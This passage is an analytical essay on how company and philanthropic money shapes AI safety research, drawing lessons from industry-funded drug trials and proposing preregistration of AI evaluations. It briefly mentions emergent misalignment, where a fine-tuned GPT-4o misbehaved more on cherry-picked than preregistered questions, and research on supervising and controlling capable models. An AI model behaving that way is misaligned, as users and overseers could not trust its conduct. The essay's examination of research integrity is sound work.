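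The keywords are crude. A paper counted under finance if it used the word "financial", and only 18% of the papers found that way were about safety. They would also miss a study of chatbots and delusions unless it used a listed word such as "sycophancy". The percentages suggest that these subjects get little attention, but they are a less reliable measure of the exact amount.

The study also cannot show that company money changes what academics do, because it compares company employees with university employees, not professors who take company grants with professors who don't. Companies may study problems that arise when systems are in use and keep the results private, while academics may avoid them because they have no access to the logs. Strauss and colleagues estimate that only 15–35% of the papers on testing dealt substantively with systems in use, with similar shares at companies and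 universities. A lack of data could explain the low share at universities at least as well as company influence.

### Citations: what company-funded papers have in common

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) addresses funding more directly, using the funders named in the acknowledgments of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share of papers that acknowledged company money rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, and public or nonprofit bodies funded about 51%.

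In those years, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited by the study's measure, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Company money may help researchers do better work, such as by paying for chips. Companies may also choose researchers whose papers would have been highly cited anyway.

Choice alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose 10% of researchers are stars whose papers become highly cited 30% of the time, while everyone else's do so 1.1% of the time. The overall rate is then

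0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1.1% ≈ 4%.

If companies give 38% of their grants to the stars, the rate for company-funded papers is

0.38 × 30% + 0.62 × 1.1% ≈ 12%,

even if the money improves nobody's work. A better test would follow the same researchers before and after they got a grant, and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed one.

The study also found that company-funded papers were more insular. They cited other company-funded papers 2% more often than papers with other kinds of funding did, and they tended to cite recent work. The 2% difference is small, and the papers' subjects might explain it. Nearly a third of company-funded papers were on language processing, a fast-moving field in which companies made several of the main advances. A paper that builds on Google's BERT has to cite company work, whoever funded the paper.

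The data end in 2022 and cover AI in general, so they are limited evidence about safety research now. They also leave out any funding that authors did not acknowledge. A count of every recent industry tie, like the one Bak-Coleman's group made for social media research, would probably give a higher figure. Neither Strauss's team nor Gnewuch and Ruas tested whether company-funded papers reach conclusions that favor the funder, a question researchers have studied for decades in drug trials.

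### Does company money help or narrow the field?

OpenAI argues for funding outside researchers so that each side can do what it does best. Its own staff can study alignment with frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers explore theories that don't fit any company's plans. The company adds that in many kinds of inquiry, "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". This argument resembles the economists' case for universities, and the projects at Yale, MIT and Stanford fit it well.

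But this division gives the companies all the work that requires a frontier model, including finding the model's faults. The Alignment Project offers money, cloud computing, credits for using models through an API, and advice from the institute's researchers, but it does not promise access to the inside of a closed model. Researchers can also get simpler access without company money. The DPO group, for example, used data that companies had published and funded its work with university and government grants.

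The argument that company money makes research more relevant is stronger. Company researchers know which problems keep appearing in training and which solutions would cost too much to use. An academic who talks to them early may avoid working for two years on a method nobody can adopt. Chip companies gave university researchers this kind of help for decades.

The same advice can narrow a field without anyone behaving badly. Suppose one student wants to study how chatbots affect lonely people and another wants to make models easier to supervise. If only the second project can get a grant, their professor will probably take on the second student, who may go on to train others in the same subject. Ten years later the department has no one who studies chatbots and loneliness, even though no funder objected to the topic.

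The Alignment Project could have a mild effect of this kind. It accepts work in economics and cognitive science as well as computing, but everything it funds has to contribute to alignment or control. Its first list of research questions was most detailed on supervising very capable models, including through debates between AI systems. UK AISI said it wanted to cover other areas in the same detail, and the imbalance partly reflected its own teams' earlier work. It also welcomed ideas not on the list.

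Whether this matters depends on what other funding is available. An alignment fund need not pay for research on loneliness, and if its £27 million is new money, other subjects lose little. The danger is greater if universities come to rely on such funds while ordinary science budgets shrink. Across AI research, public and nonprofit funding was still about five times as common as company funding in 2018–2022.

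### Philanthropy and the closed circle

Philanthropists supported AI safety research when few companies or governments did. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

Coefficient Giving's grants have since become much larger. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, more than four times the Alignment Project's first round. Of that, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, has a $36 million grant from the same funder, about as much as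 all 60 Alignment Project grants combined.

Neither Redwood nor Resolution is a university. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of its grant to outside researchers, some of whom may be academics. But Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to budget for more computing and for salaries that attract top talent. Those salaries may draw staff to nonprofits from universities that already lose people to companies.

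Critics of the field call it insular, and the links between its funders, advisers and researchers give them some support:

- Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute when it launched the Alignment Project.
- Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, is one of the project's advisers, and the institute pointed applicants to Redwood's list of research problems.
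- Yoshua Bengio is another adviser, and LawZero received one of the grants.
- MATS, a training program for new safety researchers, grew out of a student side project that received $250,000 from Coefficient Giving in 2019, as Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* recounts.
- In 2025 Coefficient Giving was also the main funder of Transformer, a publication that covers the field.

None of this is evidence of favoritism. UK AISI describes the advisers' job as guiding the project's direction, and it told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. The worry is about shared assumptions. A young researcher who thinks the field exaggerates the danger of AI escaping human control may have to persuade a training program, an employer and a funder, all of which disagree. Strauss and colleagues argue that these assumptions have already affected research, with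 concern about human extinction leading companies and some university centers to study the model itself and neglect the harm products do in use.

Defenders can reply that any young field looks like this. Few people knew enough about alignment in 2019 to judge a proposal, so the same names were bound to recur. Coefficient Giving says it gave early grantees a lot of freedom to try different approaches. Transformer also published a long article on the field's insularity, which would be surprising if the circle punished dissent. The Alignment Project attracted applicants from hundreds of institutions and funded economists at Yale and MIT.

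These replies answer the charge of favoritism better than they answer the worry about shared assumptions. The economists still had to convince the institute's alignment staff that their work was relevant. That is a reasonable requirement for an alignment fund, but it means such a fund will seldom pay for someone who thinks alignment is the wrong priority. Strauss and colleagues got their money elsewhere, from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and two other philanthropies. Strong opinions at each funder are less of a problem when a field has several unconnected funders.

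Philanthropic money also depends partly on the AI companies. Stan (September 2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of donations depended on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, have much of their wealth invested in AI. Such donors could still fund research that hurts the companies' profits, and may be proud to. But a crash in AI shares could shrink both company and philanthropic grants at the same time.

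One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI progress had stalled. Even then, universities would have to support students halfway through their doctorates, and models already in use would still need testing.

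## Drug trials paid for by manufacturers

In May 1988 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, signed a contract with the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, to compare it with three competing versions. Both sides expected Synthroid to prove better. By the end of 1990 Dong had found that all four were equivalent, and the company blocked publication of her paper until April 1997.

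### The thyroid study

Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, partly because its maker claimed that rival versions were not equivalent. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), by a deputy editor of the medical journal JAMA, describes the contract covering Dong's research, under which the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. Dong's university forbade such clauses, but it did not require central review of these contracts until 1993, and Dong assumed the wording was routine.

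Patients with underactive thyroids took each of the four versions for at least six weeks, in random order. After Dong sent in the results, Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over the original maker, spent four years attacking the study. Two university investigations found only minor problems. JAMA accepted the paper and scheduled it for January 25, 1995, but Dong withdrew it 12 days earlier. UCSF's lawyers had told her that the university would not defend the researchers if Boots sued.

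Two months later the chemical company BASF bought Boots's drug business for $1.4 billion and merged it into its subsidiary Knoll. Company employees then published their own analysis of Dong's data. The analysis reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge her group. One of the employees was an associate editor of the journal that printed it.

In November 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, found that Knoll had marketed Synthroid with misleading claims and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll dropped its objection to publication that month, after the Wall Street Journal had reported the story and the FDA had put pressure on the company. Dong's group estimated that using the other versions could save $356 million a year.

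Rennie considers the case extreme but cites a survey of 2,100 life scientists in which almost 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of those, 28%, or about 5% of everyone surveyed, had done so to slow the spread of unwanted results. In a sample of university-industry research centers, 35% of the agreements let the sponsor delete information from papers.

### How much company funding matters

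Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), which combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

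Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a product worked, for example, about 64% of company-funded ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Company-funded studies assigned patients to treatments and kept track of them as well as other studies did, and they were better at hiding which treatment each patient received. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. A regulator who judged studies only by a quality checklist would miss whatever causes the bias.

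Part of the gap may not be due to bias, because a company that has already spent heavily on a drug will usually test it in large trials only if it expects them to succeed. That doesn't explain why conclusions went beyond the results. The pattern also varies by field. *Industry-funded versus non-profit-funded critical care research* (Cristea, 2018) found no sign of it in intensive care.

### Bias without fraud

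*Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) explains that a sponsor can influence a study's question, design, analysis and reporting. One simple way is to choose a weak comparison. Suppose 30% of patients recover on a dummy pill, 45% on a new drug and 50% on an older, cheaper one. A company that tests its new drug against the dummy pill can honestly report a success, but a test against the older drug would show that patients should not switch.

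A trial can also be too short. Boots researchers published a study in which healthy volunteers absorbed Synthroid and a competing drug differently over 48 hours. But the body takes 7.6 days to clear half of a dose of this hormone, and patients take it for years. The FDA told Boots to stop distributing the article because it was misleading.

Companies or journals can also leave disappointing trials unpublished. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients.

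| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with it | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA considered only 38 of all 74 trials, published and unpublished, positive (51%). The drugs did beat placebo on average, but their advantage looked about a third larger in the journals than it was, at 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31. Turner and colleagues could not tell how often companies and authors had withheld papers and how often journals had rejected them.

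### Choosing researchers instead of corrupting them

Companies can also bias a field by funding researchers who already hold convenient views. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, many cardiologists thought these drugs would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed the idea but warned that the drugs could kill, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks to measure, whereas survival took years.

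Drug companies mostly funded the second approach. When Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and began stricter tests, the companies canceled his contracts. Morganroth did not change his views and kept his funding. He published a great deal and chaired a company-organized conference on how the FDA should evaluate such drugs. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

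Holman and Bruner built a computer model to test whether this can happen when every researcher is honest. It has 20 researchers who each test whichever treatment they think is better, share results with colleagues and update their beliefs correctly. Patients do better without the drug, with a 50% chance of success against 45% with it. Researchers measure success differently, however, so some methods make the drug look better than it is. A company pays for extra trials by researcher i if

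pᵢ > p + T,

where pᵢ is the drug's success rate by that researcher's method, p is its true rate and T is a margin set by the company. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer learns the method of one of the remaining researchers. The chance of learning from researcher k is

Eₖ / (sum of E for all remaining researchers),

where E is the number of trials each one runs per round. Productive researchers therefore train more successors.

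In a smaller version with four researchers, suppose for simplicity that each tests the drug 60 times per round and all agree that 50% of patients recover without it. Their methods give success rates of 39%, 43%, 46% and 52% for the drug, which average to the true rate of 45%. The company's margin is 3 percentage points, so it funds only the fourth researcher, Dana, and pays for 100 extra trials.

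| Stage | Researchers using Dana's method | Trials per round | Drug's apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before company funding | 1 of 4 | 240 | 45% |
| Company funds Dana | 1 of 4 | 340 | 47% |
| Dana's student replaces the first researcher | 2 of 4 | 440 | 50% |
| Another student replaces the second | 3 of 4 | 540 | 51% |

When the first researcher leaves, the newcomer has a 57% chance of learning from Dana (160 of the remaining 280 trials), compared with 33% if the company had funded nobody. A newcomer who learns from Dana uses Dana's method and so gets company money too. After two such replacements, the drug looks better than no treatment, although nobody has changed a method or misreported a result.

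Public funding can make this worse. Suppose a government agency pays for 100 more trials by anyone who already runs more than 75. Only Dana qualifies, because of the company's money, and the drug's apparent success rate at the second stage rises from 47% to 48%. In the full model, rewarding productivity this way also made researchers less likely to settle on the better treatment. Results improved when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging applicants.

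The model leaves out an important safeguard, the possibility of a trial that settles which method is right. Such a trial was eventually run for the heart drugs, and several company-funded researchers helped lead it. The model therefore best describes a field where nobody can afford such a trial or agree on what it should measure.

AI safety may be such a field. Researchers can quickly measure how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests, just as they could quickly check for a regular heartbeat, but the refusal rate may be a poor measure of how much harm the chatbot does in use. If companies mostly fund academics who study refusals, that measure could become standard without anyone being dishonest. The grants that AI companies help fund are too new for anyone to know whether this is happening.

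### Disclosure

The mildest remedy is to tell readers who paid. This would not have helped in Dong's case, because her group told JAMA about the funding from the start and the company still blocked the paper.

Readers also learn little from disclosures when almost everyone has something to disclose. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by a part of the National Institutes of Health. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, 23 had received money or medicine from companies. Disclosure sections were missing from 28% of the papers. Every other paper listed at least one author who had consulted for industry, so readers could not use the disclosures to pick out an independent trial.

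### Registering trials in advance

Registration restricts researchers more than disclosure does. Before a trial starts, they enter its design and main outcome in a public register, much as the academics who studied Facebook registered their plans. Without registration, a company could test a useless drug on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and report whichever looked best. The chance of at least one false positive would be

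1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

In 2005 leading medical journals began requiring trials to be registered as a condition of publication, and a 2007 US law required many sponsors to report the results.

Kaplan and Irvin found that 17 of the 30 heart trials they reviewed from before 2000 (57%) showed a benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) from 2000 on. All of the later trials had been registered in advance, and none of the earlier ones had. Some other heart-related measure improved significantly in 12 of the later trials, so without registration the researchers might have presented nearly half of the 25 as successes.

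The comparison cannot prove that registration caused the change. All the unregistered trials were old and all the registered ones new, so other changes around 2000 could also be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the government had become more involved in designing the trials. A shift to tougher comparisons is a less likely explanation, because about 60% of trials used a dummy pill in both periods. The dividing line also falls before the 2005 rule and the 2007 law, so the study tests early registration by one funder rather than either reform.

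Other evidence is mixed. According to *Registration of published randomized trials*, the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% to only 52% between 2005 and 2015. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favored the drug as often as unregistered ones did.

The evidence on antidepressants is more encouraging. In a follow-up to the 2008 study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much. But they had published none of the five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone. I think registration probably helped, but mainly where a journal, funder or regulator checked that researchers had done what they promised.

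### Letting outsiders check the data

Registering a trial doesn't let anyone repeat its analysis. Since the early 2010s, Yale's Open Data Access (YODA) Project has given outside researchers access to companies' trial data. Its most important partner is the health care company Johnson & Johnson, which "transfers full authority to us", co-director Joseph Ross said in Clinical Research News' *Johnson & Johnson Invests More Data In YODA Project* (2017). Researchers send proposals to Yale, which decides whether to grant access. Yale publishes each proposal with its decision, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*. Clinical Leader (2025) reports that the project had approved 431 requests by January 2025.

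This gives researchers more independence than Meta gave the academics who studied its 2020 election feeds, because Johnson & Johnson cannot turn away a researcher it expects to be critical. But a company has to volunteer first and can limit what it hands over. When Johnson & Johnson added data on medical devices, it included only products approved since early 2014, according to JD Supra.

Few companies have gone as far in sharing trial data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with company funding and classed the data from only five as available to others. Some of the rest offered another route to their data, so this figure somewhat understates access. Researchers also cannot use shared data to answer questions that the original trial was not designed to address.

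An AI company could adopt the same arrangement for records of conversations. A university body would judge requests, approved researchers would work on the records in a secure system, and the company would have no say over who was given access. Conversations are harder to anonymize than blood test results, because people describe their lives in conversations.

### What the public pays for

Companies also fund only part of the research behind new drugs. Cleary, Beierlein and colleagues (2018), in *Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016*, found NIH-funded research related to all 210 new drugs that the FDA approved in those years. The NIH spent more than $100 billion on it, about 90% of which went to basic research on the parts of the body that the drugs act on, rather than on the drugs themselves. Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Research Spending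 on New Drug Approvals*, later linked NIH funding to 354 of the 356 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019.

These figures give public research generous credit, because any paper about a drug's target counts, even if nobody at the company read it. Studies of patents give much lower figures, with public institutions the first to patent only 6–10% of new drugs. But patents miss most basic research, which produces papers rather than products. When companies found a drug by starting from a known target, public spending on the target came before spending on the drug, as one would expect if the companies had built on the public research.

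This division of work resembles the one in the economists' theory, in which universities do the early research and companies do the later stages. The problems described above come mostly from the later stages, when a company tests a product it hopes to sell. Public money for basic research does not make companies run those tests more honestly.

### What a drug regulator has that AI researchers lack

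A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until it has convinced the FDA that the drug works. To do that, it has to register the trials it will rely on, state its methods in advance and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyze.

Synthroid's maker did not face that threat when it suppressed Dong's results. Thyroid extracts had been on sale since before the drug law of 1938, and the FDA had never required the company to apply for approval of Synthroid as a new drug, so it had no license to lose. The FDA could still act against misleading marketing, and that weaker power eventually helped get the paper published.

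Neither the United States nor the EU requires developers to prove that a general-purpose AI model is safe before releasing it. Governments have other powers, and the United States used one to order Claude Fable 5 off the market. But that order followed a report from another large company and came without a public standard of evidence. An academic with similar findings would not have known where to send them or what evidence was required.

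Journals have less influence over AI companies than over drug companies. Medical editors could insist that trials be registered because drug companies wanted papers in their journals to persuade doctors. AI companies can publish a model's safety results on their own websites, and their customers do not expect peer review. Large buyers may have more influence. If hospitals or government departments bought only models that outsiders had tested, companies would have a commercial reason to allow the tests.

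Full drug-style approval would have serious drawbacks. Drug companies spend an average of $1.4 billion, not counting the cost of capital, on each new drug they bring to market, and a similar burden in AI would favor the largest firms. Success would also be hard to define. An antidepressant trial has one main outcome, while a chatbot writes code, gives medical advice and keeps lonely people company. A company may also change its model a month after approval, whereas a drug stays the same.

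### Registering an AI evaluation

Registering the tests would be cheaper and could begin without a new regulator. An entry might record:

- the exact version of the model, with its hidden instructions and filters;
- the behavior under test and one main measure of it;
- the number of questions, and the person or model that will score the answers;
- the score that would count as a failure;
- the date by which the results will appear, whatever they are.

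Research on emergent misalignment shows why registering questions in advance is worthwhile. A fine-tuned GPT-4o misbehaved far less often on preregistered questions than on those the researchers had picked for their interesting results.

AI tests also create problems that drug trials do not. Publishing the questions would let a developer train its model to pass, so the researchers would have to leave them with a third party until the test was over. A bigger problem is that AI tests are quick to repeat. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time and a company tests it on 100 fresh questions. The chance of seeing no more than one failure is

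0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 3.7%.

If the company runs the test 20 times, the chance that at least one run looks that good is

1 − 0.963²⁰ ≈ 53%.

An AI company could run a test several times, then register a "new" test with the questions from its best run. A drug company can hardly do this, because each trial takes months or years and needs hundreds of patients. So a register of AI evaluations would work only if companies also logged every run and let an auditor inspect the log.

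Registration suits tests of a stated claim, such as that a model will not help someone make a weapon, but it would be a poor rule for exploratory work. Nobody expected emergent misalignment, for example, so its discoverers could not have registered a search for it, though other groups could register their attempts to repeat the finding.

The antidepressant study suggests another way to help outside researchers. Turner's group used FDA reviews, some from the agency's website and others that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, and had no special access to the drug companies. If AI companies had to file all their safety tests with a public body, and that body released the files once a model was on sale, academics could compare what companies had found with what they had announced. They would not need the model's weights or the company's permission. The public body would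 have to remove some details first, because a report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous.
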